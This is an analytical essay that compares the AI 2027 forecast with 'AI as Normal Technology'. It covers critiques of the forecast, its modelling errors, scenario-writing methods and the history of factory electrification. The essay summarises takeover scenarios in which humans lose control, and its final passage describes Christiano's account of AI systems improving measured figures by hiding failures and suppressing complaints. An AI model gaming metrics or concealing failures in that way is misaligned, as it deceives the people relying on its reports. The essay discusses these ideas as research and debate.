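Slow institutions appear, but they rarely change the plot. The US Department of Defense is slow to integrate OpenBrain's systems because of its procurement process. In the race ending, the drug regulator approves new medicines at record speed, though this still feels painfully slow to everyone waiting. Superintelligence removes the obstacle when an institution or a factory could delay the main story. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain buys car factories and converts them to make robots, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that no such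 conversion has ever gone so fast. They explain that AIs tell each worker by phone which part to install while following up with every supplier.

The lack of attention to consumers follows partly from what the team expected. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a companion post, argues that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, companies would probably release few new models because they would rather use their resources to speed up progress. If the explosion lasts a year and happens inside the companies, there isn't much adoption to describe until it's over.

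Anton Leicht, another of the critics in the round-up, doubts that AI progress can be separated from adoption in this way. AI research needs ever more money, chips and electricity, and he argues that investors and governments will keep providing them only if they see AI being deployed quickly and successfully. The team answers that private demonstrations would keep investors happy for a year, and points to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. Leicht's argument implies that leaving adoption in the background makes the forecast wrong as well as incomplete. If the team is right, an honest forecaster would produce most of the imbalance in the table.

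The host of the YouTube channel *AI Explained* had a related worry, that AI would do well on tests long before it was useful in the economy. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the team's forecast does estimate the gap between tests and real work. The host answered that the forecast still left out some of his concerns, such as firms withholding the private data an AI would need to master specialist fields. He also objected that the forecast relied on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, when some critical work needs 99% reliability or more.

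### Writing forwards from the present

The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until it reached an ending. It threw out the draft and started again many times. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on feedback from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy rather than any particular ending. That was their approach to the race ending, which they finished first. They added the slowdown ending with a particular outcome in mind, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful one.

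Writing a scenario by asking what would happen next tends to leave out interruptions, even though the method sounds neutral. The blogger Yitzi used AI 2027 as the starting point for *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. In its reply, the team agreed that this could happen. It explained that if a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30% chance, each one probably won't happen, so the scenario includes none of them, even though at least one will probably occur.

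If there are exactly three such shocks and they are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 34%. The chance of a crash and no other shock is about 15%, and the chance of all three, as in Yitzi's version, is 3%. As in the earlier five-step example, the story with no shocks is the most likely single story, even though some delay is almost twice as likely as none. A careful forecaster with no interest in drama could arrive at a fast scenario by choosing the most likely story, so AI 2027 is weaker evidence for the plot explanation than it seems.

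When work on the scenario began, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. Later modelling and new evidence moved it to 2028 before publication. The team considered shifting the story's dates a year later but decided against it, because the change would take a lot of time without altering the implications. The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

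The team was unsure how fast AI would improve, even if it had the year right. During 2027, the scenario's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. That pace was roughly the team's median guess, and it thought progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, those ten monthly chapters would cover more than four years. The team gave no probability for the scenario as a whole.

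The group added the storytelling at a late stage and was open about it. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, volunteered to rewrite the material in an engaging style, and his co-authors joke that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are theirs. The sequence of events mostly came from people who were trying to forecast, and Alexander wrote the public version to hold readers' attention. Such a rewrite can greatly increase a scenario's readership without changing which future it depicts.

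### Readers, rivals and prizes

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, by the AI Futures Project's own count, and 166,000 watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Members of the team spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended the scenario but cautioned that "nobody has a crystal ball". US Vice President JD Vance has said he read it.

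The press focused on the date and the danger. Ross Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Kokotajlo later said he hadn't expected people to focus so much on the year. But 2027 was in the scenario's title, where a median forecast of 2028 with a long tail would have worked less well.

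The team invited readers to argue with the scenario and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. A proper contest would have been useful evidence of which futures people choose to write about when someone pays them to disagree. In September 2026, however, the website still described the prizes as planned, and none of the AI Futures Project's posts from 2025 has a title announcing a winner, so the team has apparently not awarded them. Its early round-up discusses only one alternative, Yitzi's timeline. That timeline is slower, but its events are a market crash, a confrontation over Taiwan and mass protest, so adoption doesn't drive that story either.

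The team also used bets to invite disagreement. The software entrepreneur Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the team's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted odds of 8 to 1 in a bet that the new scenario would prove less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. The team complained that most of the other bets sceptics proposed were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028.

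### What persuades the reader

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues that AI 2027 relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. He worked through the text with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, and calls it effective fiction made to look like science by its interactive graphs and many citations.

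His most specific complaint is that the scenario gives no real account of how anyone builds each numbered Agent, though each is far better than the last. Agent-2 improves because datacentres full of copies produce training data day and night. Agent-3 depends on breakthroughs with impressive names, such as "neuralese recurrence", which would let a model reason in a richer internal code than written words. At one point, when a reader might want to know how Agent-3 works, the scene moves to the White House, where the President's advisers have already seen it and take it seriously.

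This describes the prose well, but it is less complete as a criticism of the forecast, because the scenario has long appendices on several of these steps, including neuralese. Marcus himself thinks the appendix on superhuman coding makes a decent argument that it could arrive by 2027, but he objects that the main text leaves out the appendix's uncertainty. Only one of the appendix's three forecasts gave superhuman coding at least a 50% chance by 2027, and the plot requires much more than coding.

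Marcus also multiplies probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. If the story needs eight independent conditions and each has a 5% chance, the whole story has a chance of about 4 in 100 billion. He considers 5% generous but doesn't derive it. He also counts a late event as a failed one, though the rest of the sequence may still follow if an Agent arrives two years late.

The team's early round-up doesn't discuss Marcus's essay, but the scenario's introduction answers part of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that claims about the future are often too vague to check, so they made theirs as concrete as possible, knowing that this meant depicting one future out of many. Concrete claims make errors easier to find later, but this doesn't address the point that vivid detail makes a story seem more likely in the meantime.

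Finally, Marcus argues that stories of imminent AGI serve as advertising for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which need to raise enormous sums, and that a plot about Chinese theft encourages hawks in both countries. If he is right, AI 2027 works against its authors' aim of slowing the race down. He offers this as a political judgement and gives no evidence that any investor or official changed course because of the scenario.

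Other critics left the prose alone and examined the calculations. The team's timeline model used measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time that a skilled person would need. In one version of the model, this length starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up as follows:

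*4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months*

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years. The starting point makes no difference because it isn't part of the sum. Peter Johnson, who raised this problem online, joked that the model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus".

A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went further and examined the code in detail. He found that the forecasters had given this curve about 40% of the weight in one of their two methods and had not allowed for uncertainty about the 10% figure. He then drew six curves that arguably fitted the same data. Their predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

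The team admitted that it had built the accelerating trend in a quick and dirty way that made no sense for arbitrary starting points. It still saw acceleration as a real possibility, and it had relied more on its other method, which the problem affected much less. It paid the physicist $500 for finding the mistakes and promised corrections. Lifland and Kokotajlo continued to believe that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They doubted at first that the criticism would change their median much, but later said that it might.

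This dispute matters less to the story than many readers assumed, because the plot rested mostly on the judgement of a few well-informed people. By Kokotajlo's account, the team wrote the story and the timeline model in parallel and used the model mainly to check that 2027 was plausible, although figures for computing power did go straight into the scenario. One member estimated that the team spent about 5% as much effort on the timeline model as on the story. The graphs gave readers the impression that the plot had been calculated.

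Steve Newman, a software engineer and writer, questioned the speed of the later chapters using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If 1% of AI research stays at its normal pace, the whole cannot go more than 100 times faster. The team expected AI to compress roughly a century of research into a year or so, and Newman thought that at least one bottleneck would prevent this. In a reply that the team endorsed, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AIs better than the best humans at every research task would leave no hard human task to slow progress. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still matter a lot, but guessed that much better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same computing power over 100 times more useful.

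The physicist's criticism also led to an argument online about whether it is fair to persuade people with a gripping story. Some participants used the term *symmetric weapon* for a method that works equally well for true and false claims. A proof is asymmetric, because it is much harder to prove a false claim than a true one. One participant thought that emotionally gripping storytelling deserved suspicion by default, and that AI 2027 had used it, along with a publicity campaign, to gain influence. A defender replied that dozens and perhaps hundreds of people had commented on the drafts before any publicity, mostly about technical disagreements.

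Both views can be right because they concern different stages. Expert review filters the events in a story, and false claims should survive it less often than true ones. But most of the million visitors never saw the review, and they would have found an unreviewed thriller by Alexander just as gripping. A false forecast also eventually fails in public, but only years after most people have read it.

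### AI 2040 and a slower plot

*AI 2027* was a prediction, and explicitly not a recommendation. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reverses this with Plan A, which the team recommends but says is not a prediction. They still consider it plausible enough to aim for, and spent most of a year on it. In the story, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence by ten years. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

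Under the deal, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two sides also accept what the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that recalls the Cold War nuclear stand-off. The scenario compares Plan A with four other possible US responses. The team doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it predicts that the consequences in the story would follow if they did.

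| | AI 2027 | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prediction | Recommendation |
| Main actors | One company, a Chinese rival, the White House | The American and Chinese governments |
| Turning point | A committee vote in October 2027 | An international deal in 2029 |
| Superintelligence | By mid-2028 in both endings | 2040 |

AI 2040 still describes rapid change, despite its later date. According to a footnote that one reader quoted, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, even with strict limits on AI and robots. That is growth of about 70% a year. AI capabilities advance more slowly than in AI 2027, but their pace, rather than diffusion, still determines most of what happens, because governments negotiate over how fast capabilities may advance.

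AI 2040 suggests that a plot about AI doesn't need fast progress if it has a few powerful actors who make decisions on particular dates. AI 2027 contains better evidence for this, because it gives less detail in the ending where progress is faster. The race ending has only five dated chapters, three of which cover a year each, while the slowdown ending has 15, 13 of which cover a single month each. In the race ending, the AIs live through the equivalent of a century in the first half of 2028, which the story covers in a few pages. By then people have lost control and have nothing left to decide. In the slowdown ending they are still holding elections, arguing in committee and negotiating with China, and each of these gets its own one-month chapter.

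Speed still matters to both plots because it sets the deadline. The vote on Agent-4 is tense because DeepCent is two months behind, and the 2029 deal comes just in time because superintelligence is due in 2030. Without a deadline, a treaty negotiation could run for decades, as many have. A story about adoption would need something else to force a quick decision, such as an election, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy.

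It is unclear whether readers like the slower plot as much. A launch post comes too early to include visitor numbers, and a sequel to a famous scenario starts with an audience that an unknown work wouldn't have. The writing also differs, since AI 2040 lists six authors, including Greenblatt but not Alexander, who wrote the fun parts of AI 2027. If AI 2040 turned out to have far fewer readers, its slower plot would be only one of several possible causes.

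In the early comments on the launch post, one admiring reader objected that the scenario took too much for granted about politics. He said it assumes that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence against China, when most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. He also asked why a government that feared the AI companies wouldn't simply take them over. He thought a takeover would be popular and believed the legal powers for it exist. His doubt that people would behave as the plan requires is closer to the usual arguments about adoption than to most criticism of AI 2027, which was about whether machines could improve so quickly.

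### Writing a scenario to test a policy

The team defends this method with an argument that doesn't depend on predicting anything. It believes most AI policy proposals would fail what it calls scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. Someone who tries will often get stuck and find that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed or has worse side effects than its supporters admit.

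Suppose a government proposes to pause AI development if a model fails a safety test. Someone writing a story about this has to show what people do next, so they must decide who runs the test, what the company does in the week before it, and how officials respond when a foreign competitor doesn't stop. A policy paper can leave all of these questions open.

The AI Futures Project thinks such tests are rare because nobody has much reason to run them. Testing one's own proposal may expose embarrassing problems, and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. The team expected criticism for going first, and asked critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans instead of with a vague hope that things will turn out fine. As precedents, it cited the US military, which plays out wars over Taiwan in great detail, and the intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic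 planners that also use scenarios.

The argument is stronger when a policy fails the test than when it passes. If experienced people try hard and can't write a believable story in which a policy works, that is a good reason to doubt it. A believable success is much weaker evidence, because a skilled writer can make an unlikely chain of events convincing, and because the same person proposes the policy and decides how everyone else reacts to it. On the question of a government takeover, for example, a political system can respond to a threat in many ways, and the person proposing the policy may not think of the response that would defeat it. The test would be harder if opponents wrote the reactions. The team's tabletop exercises, in which different players represent different governments and companies, come closer to that than a scenario by a single group.

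The method does not require fast progress. A proposal to make hospitals liable for their AI systems' mistakes could go through the same test, with an insurer, a regulator and a hospital board making the decisions. Writing the scenario would probably reveal problems that a general discussion of adoption would miss, such as what the hospital does with its patients on the day the insurer withdraws.

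## AI as Normal Technology: slow adoption without a storyline

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are well placed to write a scenario about hospitals, insurers and regulators. Their April 2025 essay explains why these institutions take years to absorb a new technology, and the AI 2027 team has pressed them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They decline because they think nobody should write such scenarios, which may be part of the reason slow stories are scarce.

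### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages that move at different speeds. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in slides with the same title. Large language models are a method, a code editor that uses one is a product, and people who make simple apps with such tools are early adopters. Extremely personalised software would be an example of adaptation, the deeper change in how people and organisations do things.

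Methods improve fastest where a machine can practise without hurting anyone. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of training, as *Lab vs. Life* recounts. Waymo's self-driving cars build on 20 years of development, but in 2025 they still couldn't take passengers on freeways or in snow. Engineers had to test each version on real roads, where mistakes can hurt people, to get the data for the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials.

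A capable model can still make a poor product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests recall of legal knowledge, which suits a language model, much more than the skills lawyers use at work. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed highly accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

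Users then have to find out what a product is good for. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up to the essay, reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. Adoption surveys can hide how little people use a product. Roughly 40% of US adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

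Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because many people have to change rules and habits together. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. The speed of adoption also varies widely by sector. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, training and integration into clinics.

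Speeding up invention saves little time overall if adaptation is by far the longest stage. Suppose, hypothetically, that the four stages from invention to adaptation take 2, 2, 3 and 13 years. Making invention ten times faster would cut the total from 20 years to 18.2. Slow adoption can also hold back invention, because developers learn what to build next from how people use their products.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor give so little space to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better technical design can't remove them. In a footnote to the guide, they admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

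### No protagonist and few dates

So many people act along this chain that none of them could be the main character of a story. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as good news, because it gives individuals, institutions and governments many chances to shape what AI does. A regulator, a hospital board or a professional body can influence the result but can't settle it alone. In AI 2027, by contrast, a vote by ten people determines which of two futures follows.

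Adoption is also hard to date. A company releases a model on a particular day, but adoption mostly shows up as a slight change in a percentage. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. A writer could set a scene in one doctor's office, but it would be hard to choose the office or the day that mattered.

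Some of the changes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would also have very little effect. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing delays, because earlier software had already made them quick. In law and scientific research, competitors who all become more productive may just compete harder, with little gain for anyone else. Readers would have to follow much effort that hardly changes the outcome.

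Slow adoption can still produce dramatic episodes. The failure of the sepsis tool has patients in danger, a vendor with a reputation to protect and doctors who stop trusting an alarm. But it doesn't determine how AI is adopted at a bank, a school or even the next hospital, so a writer would struggle to make it the turning point of a story about AI in general.

### The reasons for refusing

Members of the AI 2027 team often ask Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like, and the two answer that it will be pretty much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035, 2045 or whichever year AI will have transformed the world by, and considers the lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that such forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview", meaning the AI 2027 team's.

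Part of their reasoning is that social effects are harder to foresee than technical ones. Most observers didn't expect AI companions to become so common or chatbots' flattery to do so much harm. Many people thought AI would soon manipulate elections, but that had not happened. They also cite Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". They call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

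Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people's choices could lead to radically different futures, including one like AI 2027. Their account is therefore a recommendation as well as a prediction, and a single dated story would make the future look more settled than they think it is. They don't try to look ahead beyond a certain point. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

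So stories about a slow future can go unwritten even when its supporters think it likely and readers would enjoy them. The effect on what gets published could be large. Suppose half of all forecasters expect slow adoption and nine in ten of them refuse to write a scenario, while the other half each write a fast one. There would then be ten fast stories for each slow one, a selection ratio of 10, even if no reader preferred fast stories.

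The principle is open to question, though. If social effects are unpredictable, an author could write several contrasting stories instead of none. AI 2027 itself has two endings that depend on a human decision. Narayanan and Kapoor do describe what they call the median outcome, a world in which controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work, but they give no dates or sequence of events. They may also have adopted the principle because they found it hard to make a story out of their subject.

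Their guide also hints at a more ordinary reason, which is that people who find slow adoption obvious have little motive to spend a year turning it into a story. Many readers told them that the thesis seemed almost tautological, and they agree that it is a very weak claim. They say they had to state it only because people who expect superintelligence see the world so differently.

### Scott Alexander's reply

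Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027 for the public, answered the essay on his co-authors' behalf in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He complained, among other things, that the team could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular year. He guessed from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they had a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind, but stressed that he was only guessing. He couldn't tell whether they would accept 25 years, or 200.

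The complaint is serious. If an account predicts slow change without specifying how slow, its supporters can describe almost any surprise as compatible with gradual change. AI 2027 took a greater risk of being proved wrong because it dated its predictions to the month.

Alexander mainly objects to the argument itself because the essay focuses on the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but their doctors can open ChatGPT today without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decision-making, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

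The 76% is hard to reconcile with the 12% in the medical association's survey. Much of the difference probably comes from the surveys asking different questions of different people. A doctor who checks a drug's side effects with AI is using it for a clinical decision, but not for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor think those who cite statistics like Alexander's confuse access with real change in how people work. Alexander thinks such informal use goes deeper than use of an official tool would, and that it has mostly bypassed the slow institutions Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

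He also doubts that self-driving cars show a general limit on how fast AI can develop. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the cars' long development may only show how much data present-day AI needs. If future systems learned from as little experience as people do, decades of road trials would no longer indicate how long development takes.

The reply also names the AI laboratories, the government and the military as the adopters who matter most in AI 2027. The laboratories can use a new model at once, without needing a regulator's approval, and Alexander expects them to use superintelligence to remove other people's bottlenecks. These three are also the main characters in AI 2027. A story about them covers most of what matters if their decisions determine what happens to everyone else, but not if the decisions of thousands of ordinary organisations do. Narayanan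 and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so it leaves out one of the three.

In their guide they decline to answer him point by point, because they think the two sides would only talk past each other. But they have made some predictions that events could contradict. In the essay, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither prediction has a date, but according to a discussion titled *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Both sides could still argue about what "fairly general-purpose" means.

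### What both groups would sign

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Several of its eleven points include dates.

| Date | What both groups said in November 2025 |
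|---|---|
| 2027 or 2028 | AI may match or beat the best human experts on most existing benchmarks |
| Early 2029 | The world will probably look basically as it did in 2025, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not discover new science independently |
| End of 2029 | It would not be very surprising if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website |

The predictions about benchmarks and flights are only about what *may* happen, so almost no result could refute them. The prediction for early 2029 is testable, because a single clear scientific discovery by an unaided machine would contradict part of it.

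The groups also named conditions under which one side would be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will be wrong if "strong AGI", which the statement defines as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply, is developed and deployed within a decade. They also expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. This partly provides the commitment Alexander had asked for.

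Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published AI 2027. They agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Even so, all five forecasters behind AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology thought an ordinary-looking start to 2029 was more likely than not. Neither group has written that future as a story.

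### Invention and use in history

Nobody can yet check these views against what happens by 2035, but historians can look for a similar imbalance in accounts of the past, where they know what happened. *From innovation to use* (Edgerton, 1999) argued that most English-language history of technology is about innovation, and wrongly treats innovation and technology as the same subject. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg had made a similar complaint in a 1982 essay. In a passage that Edgerton quotes in a Spanish-language article, Rosenberg wrote that historians had kept asking who did something first and had paid so little attention to adoption that diffusion might as well not have existed.

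David Edgerton (2008) developed the argument for general readers in *The Shock of the Old*. Near the start he retells a news story about a record-breaking unmanned aircraft. Its type of engine was decades old and had powered a British missile designed in the 1950s. An aeroplane from the 1950s carried the aircraft into the air, and the aircraft flew only a little faster than test pilots had in the 1960s. Edgerton's version has the same facts as the news story but doesn't make the flight sound like the beginning of a new age.

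Edgerton wants historians to study what people actually used. Times Higher Education's *Rocket science no match for a washing appliance* explains that this often meant reliable, old-fashioned things such as bicycles, horses and spinning wheels, which stayed in use through much of the 20th century. In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, the historian Steven Shapin noticed that his own laptop had a keyboard layout patented in 1878. According to the review in American Scientist, Edgerton holds that no single, integrated narrative can cover these histories, because old and new techniques coexist, combine and sometimes return.

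In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a parallel criticism of accounts of national power, which often focus on which country pioneered the decisive technology. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, he argues that past shifts in power depended on which country built the institutions to spread a technology across its economy. Narayanan and Kapoor drew on Ding's work, as *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out, so his conclusion isn't independent support for theirs. If he is right, a race between two laboratories is a poor summary of the rivalry between the US and China.

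Writers may focus on rapid AI progress because they expect it. But expectations about the future can't explain why histories favor inventors, so something about invention seems to attract writers whatever the facts. Invention could make a better plot, but it could also be that inventors leave patents and papers behind, and that companies and countries like to celebrate their firsts.

### How factories took up electricity

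The electrification of American factories is a good example, because a short story about it would barely overlap with a long one. The short one could start in 1882, when Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. By the next year, somebody was probably using it to drive factory machinery. In 1885 Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, brought out reliable motors of more than one horsepower. An author could end the story there, with the invention complete and the age of steam apparently over.

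*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

Early buyers of large electric motors usually put one where the steam engine had been and left the shafts and belts in place. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. Some manufacturers then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting.

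The largest gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Removing the belts made room overhead for cranes and better lighting, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. Manufacturers commonly reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Energy savings, the original selling point, mattered little because fuel for generating electricity usually made up 0.5% to 3% of production costs. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

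| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | About 25% |
| 1919 | Over 53% |
| 1929 | About 78% |

The change was slow because few owners wanted to scrap working equipment, toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors, and cheap power from large utilities became widely available only in the 1910s. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses, and one shoe factory in Maine turned its shafts with an electric motor until 1962. In the figures Devine reproduces, output per hour of work rose by 87% in the 40 years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten.

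Electricity wasn't the only cause of that surge, so an accurate story of electrification also has to cover factory organisation and immigration law. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the surge to a new way of running factories around electric power, which saved capital as well as labour. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that new limits on immigration made workers more expensive, which gave owners more reason to hire skilled people and let them use the autonomy that electricity gave them.

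Sarma and colleagues warn that AI may not repeat these delays. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, and that AI reached adoption rates in two years that the internet took about five to reach. Anthropic, which sells AI, adds that people need no special training to use a chatbot. But adoption figures would also have counted a mill owner who had only just attached a motor to his old shafts. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines firms' use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, concludes that adoption is only the beginning of deployment and warns against equating it with an immediate transformation in productivity.

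### What historians make of the charge

David Hochfelder, reviewing *The Shock of the Old* for fellow historians, calls it provocative and uses "we" for the profession it criticises. He also notes that Edgerton objects to the word "diffusion" as well as "invention" and "innovation". Studying diffusion still means following a novelty outwards from its source. By that standard, Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages are centred on innovation, because they start with a new method and trace its spread. A historian of use might start with a hospital and ask which of its tools, old and new, the staff relied on.

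The charge also needs some qualification, because historians had already described adoption in detail, although in specialist journals that few outsiders read. Devine published his study 16 years before Edgerton's essay, and he could cite engineers who had argued about shafts and motors since the 1890s. Writing on AI may be divided in a similar way, with popular stories covering laboratories and economics papers covering adoption.

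Stories about diffusion can have a protagonist too. *American Genesis*, Thomas Hughes's history of American technology, compares Henry Ford with Samuel Insull, who built up Chicago's electricity supply. Insull bought and merged utilities, and his systems included dams, control centres and brokerage houses as well as generators. He had enough ambition and power to be a main character. But Ford's factories drew the public's attention, even though other systems of the time were more advanced, because people could see and feel gears and found electricity mysterious. On this account, having little to show is a bigger problem for stories about adoption than a lack of characters. AI is no easier to see than electricity, which may be one reason scenario writers give it names, voices and secret plans.

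### The essay's readers

*AI as Normal Technology* found a large audience even though it has no storyline. Within one month in 2025, three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* discussed it in depth, one co-written by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *The Economist* and *MIT Technology Review* covered it, Narayanan presented it at a World Bank conference, and he and his co-author began to expand it into a book. The journalist Derek Thompson was still weighing its argument in 2026 and thought it seemed to fit much of the evidence.

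Comparison with AI 2027 probably helped the essay. It came out two weeks after the scenario by coincidence, because its date depended on a symposium at Columbia University's Knight Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that this timing played a big role in the essay's success. *The New Yorker* and *Prospect* both discussed the two texts together, so some readers must have found the essay through the scenario. We don't know how many people read the essay, so we can't compare its readership with the scenario's million visitors.

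*AI as Normal Technology* had advantages that didn't depend on a storyline. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell thought its title could become a catchphrase on the scale of "surveillance capitalism". *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic himself, would like it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor also met many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries who already had similar views but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. These readers wanted a framework for their decisions, and an argument could provide one without a story.

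Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged again in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They had predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should have changed how convincing their argument was. Many of their new readers had apparently mistaken an essay about adoption for a forecast that AI progress was slowing down.

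## Attempts to tell slow AI catastrophes as stories

The future Narayanan and Kapoor describe is slow and has no catastrophe, and either feature could put storytellers off. Other writers expect AI to spread gradually and still bring about the worst possible result. In their accounts, firms, governments and ordinary people hand over one task after another to AI until humans no longer control their own societies, and humanity may eventually die out. This can happen without any machine planning a takeover. These slow catastrophes therefore help to test whether fast futures get attention because their stakes are high.

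### Going out with a whimper

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejects the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He expects AI to be much better at goals that are easy to measure than at the goals people really have. A police force can find out by trial and error what lowers the number of reported crimes, but it is much harder to find out what actually prevents crime. AI would therefore help the force improve its figures, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Companies would similarly use AI to improve their profit figures, and legislators would use it to appear to be solving problems.

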